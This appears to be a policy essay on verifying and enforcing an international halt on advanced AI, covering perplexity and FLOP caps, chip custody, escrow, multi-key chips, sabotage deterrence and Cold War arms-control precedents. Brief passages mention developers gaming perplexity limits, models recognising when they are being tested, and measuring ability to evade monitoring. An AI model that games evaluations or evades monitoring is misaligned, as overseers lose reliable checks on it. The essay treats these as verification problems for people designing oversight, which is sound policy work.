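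These projections may exaggerate how much a small project would gain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of four in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Many real innovations also help more at larger scales. A project with a hundred chips might therefore get much less than the full 216-fold benefit, while one with 10,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, might get most of it.

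An evader would also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a hidden project had as much research labour as a leading laboratory but only 1% of its computing, the formula implies that it would progress at about 13% of the laboratory's pace. If AI agents multiplied its labour by ten, it would progress at about 45% of that pace. Over three years, the project would make its chips about twice as effective without the agents and about eleven times as effective with them. The exact exponents are uncertain, but the comparison suggests that limits on people will matter less as AI takes over research, while limits on computing will still slow progress.

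The enforcing power will therefore have a reasonable case for updating its enforcement AI from time to time, but a dishonest government could make the same case. One compromise would allow updates only by methods on the draft's approved list, on a schedule the rival had accepted, with the new model under joint custody. The two governments would still have to agree on how strong the evaders had become.

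### A supervised "shadow" project

One suggestion is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they think a secret project might have, and see how far it gets. A MIRI researcher discusses this idea as a response to the objection that a halt would leave governments "flying blind", but does not take a firm position.

The argument for a shadow project is that uncertainty grows with time. After ten years without frontier research, there might be nobody who knows what 50,000 hidden chips could do. A shadow project could help find out, much as security teams break into their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. If the project achieved little, the enforcing power would have a weaker case for updating its own AI.

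The objection is that the authorities would be building what they had forbidden. The researcher says the proposal sometimes sounds like asking the good guys to "chase a ghost off of a cliff". If international supervision could make such work safe, there would be little reason for a halt. Governments could instead enforce *responsible scaling policies* worldwide, which require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The researcher thinks that approach would be safer than the current situation but would still carry an unacceptable risk of losing control. The post leaves the question to negotiators.

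The shadow project would need most of a year for a 10^26 run at the low end of the same researcher's guess about hidden chips, but only days at the high end, where it might be the most powerful AI programme in the world. The authorities could run small experiments and extrapolate, but they might underestimate the danger because techniques that look unimpressive in a small test may work much better at scale.

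A shadow project run by the enforcing power alone would give it a legal excuse to do what its rival most fears. Even a joint project would produce methods that participants could take back to their own countries. If the authorities went ahead, they would need to keep the results as secure as the models but still tell each government enough to set policy.

### Exemptions for safety research

Some safety research would have to continue, because the halt is supposed to last until researchers learn to control advanced AI. Much of that research can use existing models. For example, researchers can study why a model lies without training a stronger one.

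But safety researchers may eventually ask for more capable models to study. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where people might not be able to recover from a failure. This is a reason both to grant the request and to refuse it. An exemption would need to specify how capable the model could be, who could use it and what would happen to it afterwards.

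It is also hard to tell a project's purpose from its methods. Better ways to make a model follow instructions would help with safety, but they would also make the model more useful to companies and armies. Patell and Guest note that governments and developers already have their own reasons to pay for this work, so spending more on it is weak evidence of restraint. Testing for dangerous capabilities creates another problem, because testers may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and somebody has to keep that version secure.

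A rival could reasonably accept an exemption for work that stayed within the ordinary limits and used the frozen model. It should be much more suspicious of an exemption for a large new training run, especially one at a secret site. Joint supervision would help, as would a rule requiring the researchers to destroy the new weights when they finish.

### How to measure a cap

All of these arrangements depend on a way to tell when a model has become too capable. The MIRI draft sets its limit in FLOP, but a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Another possible measure is *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026).

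A model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of about 0.69 means that the model's prediction of each token is, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. The score is also called *pretraining loss* because developers measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

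Pachocki believes that progress in prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects more of them to appear at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called in general terms for agreed limits and safeguards before each step up. These proposals were meant to pace development rather than halt it, but a halt could use the same measure.

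Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it accounts for better pretraining algorithms. If a new method lets a developer reach the same score with a sixth of the computing, the developer's position relative to a perplexity limit doesn't change. Perplexity can also fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models on the company's unpublished code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer would cross Pachocki's whole 0.68 to 0.70 window in about seven weeks.

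Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but argued that it had three drawbacks as a limit, the most serious being that it ignores reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's capability index, as 凤凰网科技 and Radar Digital reported them.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
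| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic tested the models under different settings. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, so a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed GPT-5.2.

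Kaplan also argued that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that a model's loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

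A limit on pretraining would still push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories could use the time to find better ways to train models.

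Ivanov compared 19 publicly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A perplexity limit would therefore have slowed progress by about half at most, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% for the remaining pace. Ivanov warns that this may not apply to the leading companies' private models. If it does apply to them, a halt based on perplexity alone would be closer to a slowdown.

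Comparing scores from different developers is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, and each has a total uncertainty of 140. If one divides the paragraph into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 1.0 and 0.7. Inspectors could correct this by dividing total uncertainty by the length of the text instead, as long as they tested every model on the same material and kept it secret beforehand.

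The case for FLOP limits also weakened when Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, even some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that total includes reinforcement learning and calls the figure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A reply to the post cautions that the largest models, such as Fable, may still have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. The MIRI draft's 10^24 limit would still catch a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, but the margin would shrink as algorithms improve.

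Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what a rival fears, but they require more access, of the kind Anthropic plans to give its embedded evaluators. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which may make tests less reliable.

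FLOP limits have flaws, but they offer one advantage to a rival checking an enforcing power. Inspectors can measure a model's perplexity or capability only if they have access to the model. If they have found the state's chips, they can count them to put a rough upper limit on how much training the state could have done, including training of models it has never shown them.

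## What institutions or forfeits could bind the enforcer?

The enforcing power can punish an ordinary member state when inspectors find hidden chips there, but if they find them in the enforcing power itself, someone else has to rule on the evidence and act on the ruling. A treaty could give that job to other states, or the enforcing power could agree in advance to forfeit something valuable if it cheats.

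### A council with two vetoes

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council has the final say, and its first members would be the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work, and its director-general can change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

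If China accuses the United States of secret training, Washington must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If China is still not satisfied, it can go to the Council, which can order more monitoring, make an offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the consensus rule presumably covers these decisions too, so the United States could block them all. It could also block action by the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

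Scher and colleagues have the American and Chinese intelligence agencies check compliance independently, rather than relying on the Council to restrain its own members. They also require the technical body to pass everything it learns to both countries unfiltered. Any party with credible evidence of forbidden development may then take "protective actions" without waiting for a ruling, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, it must try sanctions and other milder measures first. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but condemning one would again take consensus, so China could veto a finding that its attack on an American data centre was unjustified.

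Each enforcer is therefore restrained by what the other can discover and is willing to do about it. The draft bars states from retaliating against a proportionate protective action, but an American government probably would not comply after a Chinese missile hit a data centre in Virginia.

Third countries have much less protection. Brazil could file a complaint and, in principle, take protective action, but it could not force an inspection. The Council may invite selected states to its discussions and show them sensitive evidence, but they have no vote, and the Council can amend the agreement without them.

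### An international body that holds the chips

An international organisation could instead take custody of most of the world's AI chips, gather them at a few guarded sites and let states use them remotely for approved work. It could respond to a violation by withdrawing access in steps, first to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to the chips. Its members would vote on each step, and no country would have a veto.

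The voting rule could make it easy to stop a suspicious project. If 30% of members can order a shutdown, six states in an organisation of twenty are enough, and an accused enforcing power needs at least fourteen others to side with it to prevent one. The same rule would let any six states shut down a legitimate data centre to extract a concession.

The location of the chips may matter more than who votes. If the chips were in Nevada, the United States could send in troops and run them itself. The organisation would then have to rely on off-switches inside the chips, or on a member being willing to bomb the site. Chips on neutral territory would be harder to seize, but the United States and China would have to send much of their computing industry abroad.

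An organisation with most of the world's AI chips would be well placed to build superintelligence, so states would have to check that it, too, was not doing so. Its charter could forbid it to use advanced AI except for narrow purposes such as safety research. Its members would still want to control the off-switches themselves.

### Chips that need several keys

Hardware could make some of these decisions harder to ignore. Scher and colleagues mention two possibilities but leave both out of their draft. In the first, the United States and China install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so that either can permanently disable the other's chips. In the second, every new chip stops working unless several states keep renewing its licence.

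If n states hold keys and k of them must approve a renewal, n − k + 1 refusals stop the chips. If four of five key-holders must approve, two refusals are enough. If only three of the five must approve, the United States and two allies could keep American chips running whatever China did.

The length of the licence limits how much computation a cheater can do before the chips stop. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a monthly licence would leave just enough time for a run of that size. A weekly licence would allow about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a daily licence would allow about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the draft's training limit. Licences could therefore keep a violation small, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

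An enforcing power that ignored the other key-holders would have to defeat the locks or use older chips that never had any. It physically holds the hardware and probably has the engineers to try to defeat the locks. It would also have a serious objection to the scheme, because a rival could switch off the enforcer's chips at the start of a war. It would probably ask to exempt the chips that run its enforcement AI and military systems, which are the ones the rival would worry about most.

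| Arrangement | Who can block a ruling against the enforcer | Who can act on a violation | What happens if the enforcer ignores the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | The enforcer itself | The other council member, on its own | The other member uses sanctions, sabotage or force, or restarts its own AI development |
| International custodian | A large majority of members | The custodian, or a minority with shutdown power | The enforcer loses access if the chips are abroad, but may seize them if they are on its territory |
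| Chips with several keys | Enough key-holders to renew the licences | Enough key-holders to refuse | The chips stop, unless the enforcer has removed the locks or kept older chips |

### What domestic law can add

Rivals may also ask whether the enforcing state's own law forbids what it has promised not to do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines superintelligence broadly enough to include a system that merely matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier AI and supervise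 the destruction of any superintelligence.

Such a law would reassure a rival more about OpenAI or Google than about the Pentagon. The ban applies to any "person or entity", but Sanders and Casar do not say whether that includes military and intelligence programmes. They would also pause other advanced AI development only until the new agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that developers could then deploy advanced systems with federal approval, and that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

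Even a law that plainly covered the government would be easier to undo than the destruction of chips. Congress cannot stop a later Congress from repealing a statute by passing a new one. Opponents in the Senate can usually delay a repeal unless 60 senators vote to proceed. But a president might not need a repeal, because the administration could decline to prosecute, leave the agency without a head or read the law very narrowly.

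American presidents have read the limits on their war powers narrowly. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who uses force without the approval of Congress to report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Patell and Guest recount that the government argued that air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", so the deadline did not apply, and that strikes in Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. Stronger laws can also leave gaps. A 2014 reform bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. Under a superintelligence ban, government lawyers could classify a secret training run as a safety test.

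Domestic law would still make cheating harder. A secret project would need staff willing to risk prison or confident that the president would pardon them. If Congress repealed the ban openly, rivals would at least get a warning.

### Chips held in escrow

In an *escrow* arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Patell and Guest think AI chips would be a good deposit. The United States could house them in a jurisdiction where it has little control and keep using them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its word. Adapted to a halt, the arrangement might work like this:

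1. The United States sends two million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world's frontier AI chips, to several other countries. At 2025 prices they are worth about $62 billion.
2. American companies use the chips over the internet for work that the halt permits, while the hosts monitor them.
3. If an agreed body finds that the United States has hidden chips or trained a forbidden model, the hosts destroy the deposit.
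4. If it finds no violation, the chips stay abroad until the halt ends.

If the hosts had to return the chips on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then and cheat the next day. Remote use makes a fixed date less necessary, because a government that can still use its chips has less reason to demand them back. Patell and Guest also consider returning the deposit a set time after the United States reaches some level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. That would make little sense in a halt, since nobody is supposed to reach the next level.

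How large would the deposit have to be? In the earlier inspection example, V is the value of a secret lead, K is the penalty for getting caught and p is the chance that inspectors find the project in time. Rearranging the condition for abstention gives

K ≥ V × (1 − p) / p

A deposit can compensate for slightly imperfect inspections, but not for bad ones. Suppose a secret AI project would give the enforcing power a lead worth 100. If inspectors have an 80% chance of finding the project, the deposit has to be worth at least 25 to the enforcing power to deter it. That minimum rises to 100 if the chance is 50%, and to 400 if it is 20%.

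Losing $62 billion would probably not deter a government that expected to dominate the world. Losing the computing power could hurt the government more, because other members could refuse to sell it replacements. But the enforcing power would choose which chips to send, and would probably keep its most sensitive work at home. Forfeiting the deposit might therefore badly hurt American companies and their customers without affecting a secret government project.

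Choosing the host is difficult. China would be the most willing to destroy American chips, but it might also invent a violation or steal the models running on them. A small neutral country would have less reason to do either, but could hardly resist American pressure. Each great power could host the other's chips, so that both had something to lose. Whoever the host is, it would be better to destroy forfeited chips than to let the host keep them, since the prospect of gaining two million chips would give it an incentive to find a violation.

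A much stronger enforcing power might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed aggression, so the United States would have to attack its adversary and the escrow site at once. Spreading the chips among several hosts would make it harder to capture them all. If American forces had a 70% chance of capturing the chips intact at each of four sites, and the attempts were independent, they would have only a 24% chance of capturing every chip. On average, though, they would still recover 70% of the chips, so a deposit worth 100 would deter cheating only as much as one worth 30 that could not be recaptured.

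Discovering a secret project early would help, but less against a lone enforcer. It must already be able to overpower other countries to police them, so it might recover its chips from a small host before its secret project had produced anything.

A secret AI breakthrough could also make the deposit seem trivial to the enforcing power. Suppose the deposited chips are worth 1% of its annual output, and the breakthrough makes its economy grow by 30% a year. After ten years the economy would be almost fourteen times as large, and the same deposit would be worth about 0.07% of annual output. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Increasing the deposit would work only if the enforcing power kept paying, and a government that had just achieved a breakthrough might stop.

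### Penalties that start automatically

An escrow deposit is no use if the depositor can veto the finding that it cheated. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a way around this. The deal gave Iran relief from UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. If any participant reported a serious failure to carry out the deal, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council passed a resolution by a deadline to continue the relief. This mechanism is known as *snapback*. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto only the resolution to continue the relief, which would let the sanctions return.

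Patell and Guest treat snapback as a partial precedent for automatic penalties on a state with powerful AI. In the MIRI draft, an accused member goes unpunished if the Council deadlocks. If the draft used snapback, the United States would lose its deposit or its chip licences after a complaint by China, unless both members agreed to cancel the penalty. A complaint by the United States would have the same effect on China.

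Either government could abuse this power, so the treaty would need a minimum standard of evidence and someone to judge whether a complaint met it. Honest mistakes are also a danger. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over twenty years is about 18%. The larger the penalty, the more certain the enforcing power will want to be that nobody can fake the evidence. Temporarily locking its chips would do less damage than destroying them if the penalty were imposed by mistake, but it would also be a weaker deterrent.

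Patell and Guest are unsure whether there should be any way to stop the penalty once it has begun. A dominant state might exploit a cancellation procedure to escape punishment, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous.

Sanctions also depend on other countries choosing to apply them. An automatic rule can formally restore sanctions, but it cannot make governments give up trade with the United States. Mechanical penalties would avoid this problem. For example, a switch could cut power to a country's important military data centres when sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. Under a halt, the sensors would have to detect secret training, which is much harder to recognise than a missile attack.

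Rivals may already have a crude version of such a switch. Patell and Guest point to Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that has maintained access to critical infrastructure in the United States. American agencies have linked it to the Chinese state. But an enforcing power could remove the intruders, or build a new data centre without an official switch. A treaty could make building one a violation that triggers the penalty, but inspectors would first have to find the data centre.

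### Destroying chips and factories

If the enforcing power destroyed its chips and the means to make more, it would be unable to cheat for a long time, even if penalties did not deter it. Scher and colleagues do not require this, because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They apply it only to states that withdraw, which must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either destroy their large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them to places the Council approves.

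A small state might have to comply with the rule, but the United States could announce its withdrawal, refuse to give up anything and start training. During the notice period, 100,000 H100s could complete twelve training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The rule would bind an enforcing power only if other states already had some hold over its chips, such as a kill switch or a deposit.

Destroying the chips at the start of the halt would avoid this problem but make any hidden chips more valuable. Suppose the United States has ten million declared H100-equivalents and 100,000 hidden ones. The hidden chips add only 1% to its total. If every country then destroyed its declared chips, those 100,000 might be the largest AI cluster in the world, and other countries would need years to build anything comparable. Countries should therefore search for hidden chips before they destroy the declared ones.

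If only American chip factories closed, the United States could still buy chips abroad, since the most important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Closing all advanced factories would also cut off the world's supply of new processors for phones and ordinary computers.

The enforcing power could keep a small number of chips for enforcement AI and destroy the rest. If it kept only 1,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take eight years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice. But so few chips might not be enough for the surveillance and cyber operations that a lone enforcer would want. Countries that admitted inspectors would probably find it easier to agree on a low number.

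### Leaving data centres open to sabotage

An enforcing power that kept its chips could deliberately leave them exposed to attack. This idea comes from *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, a deterrence strategy proposed in 2025 and named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that seemed aimed at it. They might start with cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres or power stations. To make this less dangerous, they would build data centres far from cities, let others see enough to avoid misunderstandings, and explain in advance what would provoke each kind of attack.

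This arrangement would appeal to a rival because the rival would not have to persuade a council or trust a foreign host. It could act as soon as its own intelligence services were convinced. The arrangement could also exist alongside a halt, and the protective actions in the MIRI draft are a legal version of it.

But a rival can only sabotage the data centres it can find. An enforcing power that left its declared data centres undefended might still have a hidden one under a mountain. Better AI could also help the enforcing power defend its networks, so the threat of sabotage might weaken as a secret project advanced.

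Even successful sabotage may be a weak deterrent. If the rival destroys only the secret project, the penalty K in the inspection example is zero. The rival would have to threaten something else the enforcing power valued, such as its legitimate data centres, and that would make retaliation more likely. Between nuclear-armed states, a limited cyberattack is a more believable threat than a large missile strike, but the damage is easier to repair.

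A lone enforcer would find this arrangement especially hard to maintain, because it would need enough power to shut down any other country's AI project while leaving its own data centres open to attack. States trying to evade the halt could attack those data centres to disable the AI used to detect them.

### Small steps first

No government is likely to accept kill switches or send a tenth of the world's AI chips abroad as its first act of cooperation. Scher and colleagues therefore sketch a gradual route to their agreement, which they describe as hypothetical rather than a recommendation. The first four of its six stages lead up to the halt. In the last two, countries solve the problems that justified the halt and then build superintelligence safely.

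| Stage | Main steps | What a rival could learn about the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint declaration, a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, limited declarations about chips and research | What it is willing to say publicly |
| 2 | Secure communication lines, yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres, advance notice of large training runs | Whether its reports match foreign intelligence |
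| 3 | Negotiations on the full limits, trials of chip-use verification | Whether it lets inspectors work properly |
| 4 | The halt itself | Whether it gives up capability it could have had |

The United States and China have begun to take steps of this kind, such as the incident channel they agreed in September 2026.

The size of each step matters once countries start to give up chips. Suppose two states have five million each and agree to destroy 500,000 each in every round. A state that cheats in the first round has five million chips to its rival's 4.5 million, an advantage of 11%. If it cheats in the ninth round, it has twice as many as its rival, and in the tenth its rival has none. If both sides instead destroy 10% of their remaining chips each round, a cheater never gets more than 11% ahead in a single round. Cutting the stocks by 95% would then take 29 rounds, or just over seven years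 at four rounds a year. Hidden chips would distort this calculation, and more so as the declared stocks shrank.

A state's record of keeping small promises may be weak evidence that it will keep large ones. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the enforcing state is sincere, and that a sincere state would keep each early promise 99% of the time, since even honest governments make mistakes. If the promises require almost no sacrifice, a state that plans to cheat later might keep each one 95% of the time, and ten kept promises should raise the rival's estimate only to about 60%. If each promise requires enough sacrifice that a future cheater would keep it only 70% of the time, ten kept promises should raise the estimate to about 97%. But a state that expects a great prize at the end will probably accept many sacrifices along the way, so the 60% figure may be closer to the truth.

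The early stages are useful mainly because they produce chip registers, tested sensors and experienced inspectors, which make later cheating easier to detect whatever the government's motives were for agreeing to them. The trials in stage 3 could also reveal loopholes before anyone depends on the equipment.

Forfeits could grow with the stakes. The enforcing power might deposit 100,000 chips in stage 2 and two million by stage 4, when a secret lead would be worth far more. Its rivals would have to make sure it deposited the last and largest instalment before they gave up their own frontier projects, because it would have less reason to do so afterwards.

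## Have earlier powers that policed a ban been believed?

Since 1945 the United States has several times asked other countries to give up a weapon and promised to give it up too. None of these cases closely matches an AI halt, because the United States never had the power to make everyone else comply. But each offers some evidence about what a powerful state gave up, what others could check, whether they believed that state, and why. The evidence is best for biological weapons, because a former Soviet official has described what he and his colleagues thought as they inspected American laboratories.

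### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and look for secret projects. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history. The earlier American plan he worked from had left out penalties, to avoid suggesting that Washington mistrusted the Soviet Union.

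Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, according to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). The American delegation reportedly saw no difference in principle between the two proposals. According to *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*, a newspaper report from July 1946, the delegates still had to decide whether to outlaw the weapons in a separate treaty or tie the ban to a workable system of control.

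The order mattered because either one would have left one side exposed for a time. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own bomb project and admitted foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then found reasons to delay, Moscow could have done little about it. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building one. Inspectors could eventually have counted American bombs, but in 1946 they could not have checked whether the United States would keep a promise to destroy them later.

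The historian David Holloway describes the Soviet response in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, drawing on documents from Stalin's files. On 29 October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. Two weeks earlier a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, had warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Molotov got Stalin's permission to propose permanent inspection bodies, but these would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

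In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The two sides were still arguing about the order of steps in November 1948, when a draft directive for Soviet delegates described quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

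A better guarantee from Washington would probably not have changed the outcome. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American bombs either. Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt the American promise, but that doubt also gave them a respectable reason to refuse inspections they did not want.

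An enforcing power that promised to delete its best AI models once everyone else had halted would face the same objection that Baruch did. It would also face a problem he did not, because a country can keep a copy of a model it has deleted but not of a bomb it has dismantled. The balance of power would differ too, since the Soviet Union was three years away from its first bomb in 1946, while China already has advanced AI that it would have to give up.

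### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union, both nuclear-armed, were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each country wanted to be able to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The two sides also disagreed about treaty language and how inspections would work.

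Both numbers came from political judgements rather than from technical experts. Those judgements concerned how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying the inspectors might do on site.

An invented example shows why technical knowledge could not settle the matter. Suppose instruments record 70 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

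| Secret tests among the 70 tremors | Chance that three inspections find at least one | Chance that seven inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 68% |

Both numbers would look hopeless to someone worried about a single secret test, but the difference between them would be large to someone who thought a useful weapons programme needed ten tests a year. Real inspectors would do better because they would go to the most suspicious places first.

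Supporters and opponents of a test ban had a similar argument about whether a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, writes that opponents assumed conditions that made cheating easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test.

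The two governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so the treaty they signed later in 1963 left those tests out. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and trying out methods that went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Technical work can therefore come before political agreement, but Daley doubts that AI negotiators could wait that long.

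In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other, so one undetected nuclear test would not have changed much. An undetected AI project might give one state a lasting lead. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are equally vulnerable, and that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint. Governments would therefore probably demand more certainty about secret AI training than they did about secret nuclear tests, and they failed to agree on how much certainty they needed about the tests.

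### What the United States gave up in 1969

Germ weapons are harder to inspect than missiles because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. They also provide the clearest case of a great power publicly and unconditionally giving up a whole class of weapons.

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme. According to *Biohazard*, the memoir of Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, American scientists had been studying 22 microorganisms, and about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. The military destroyed its stocks over the next two or three years while American and foreign reporters watched. Most of the buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the American programme, went to the National Cancer Institute. A small army medical unit stayed to work on vaccines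 and other defences.

This was less of a sacrifice than it looked, because Nixon's advisers had told him that biological warfare was impractical, and the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons. A government gives little evidence of general restraint when it gives up something it does not much want. Frontier AI is different because its owners expect it to be enormously valuable. Giving it up would be a much greater sacrifice, but a state would also have a much stronger reason to cheat.

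Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty to make the ban universal. The British draft prohibited research and provided for on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows defensive work, and it gives no country the right to inspect another.

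Soviet officials made one early visit, in August 1972, when the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four around former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly started, so they saw the buildings much as the army had left them. Petrovsky later complained that the visit had been superficial (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

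### What Soviet officials believed

At the end of 1971, by contrast, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. From 1975 the programme broke the convention. It eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including plants that could have begun making thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

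Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, became first deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of this work. He recalls that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon at all and thought the Americans had just become better at hiding their work. The army's medical unit at Fort Detrick grew every year and employed people who had once made weapons. Some Americans accused the CIA of keeping biological agents after 1969, and Soviet officials read about the accusations in press reports and transcripts of congressional hearings.

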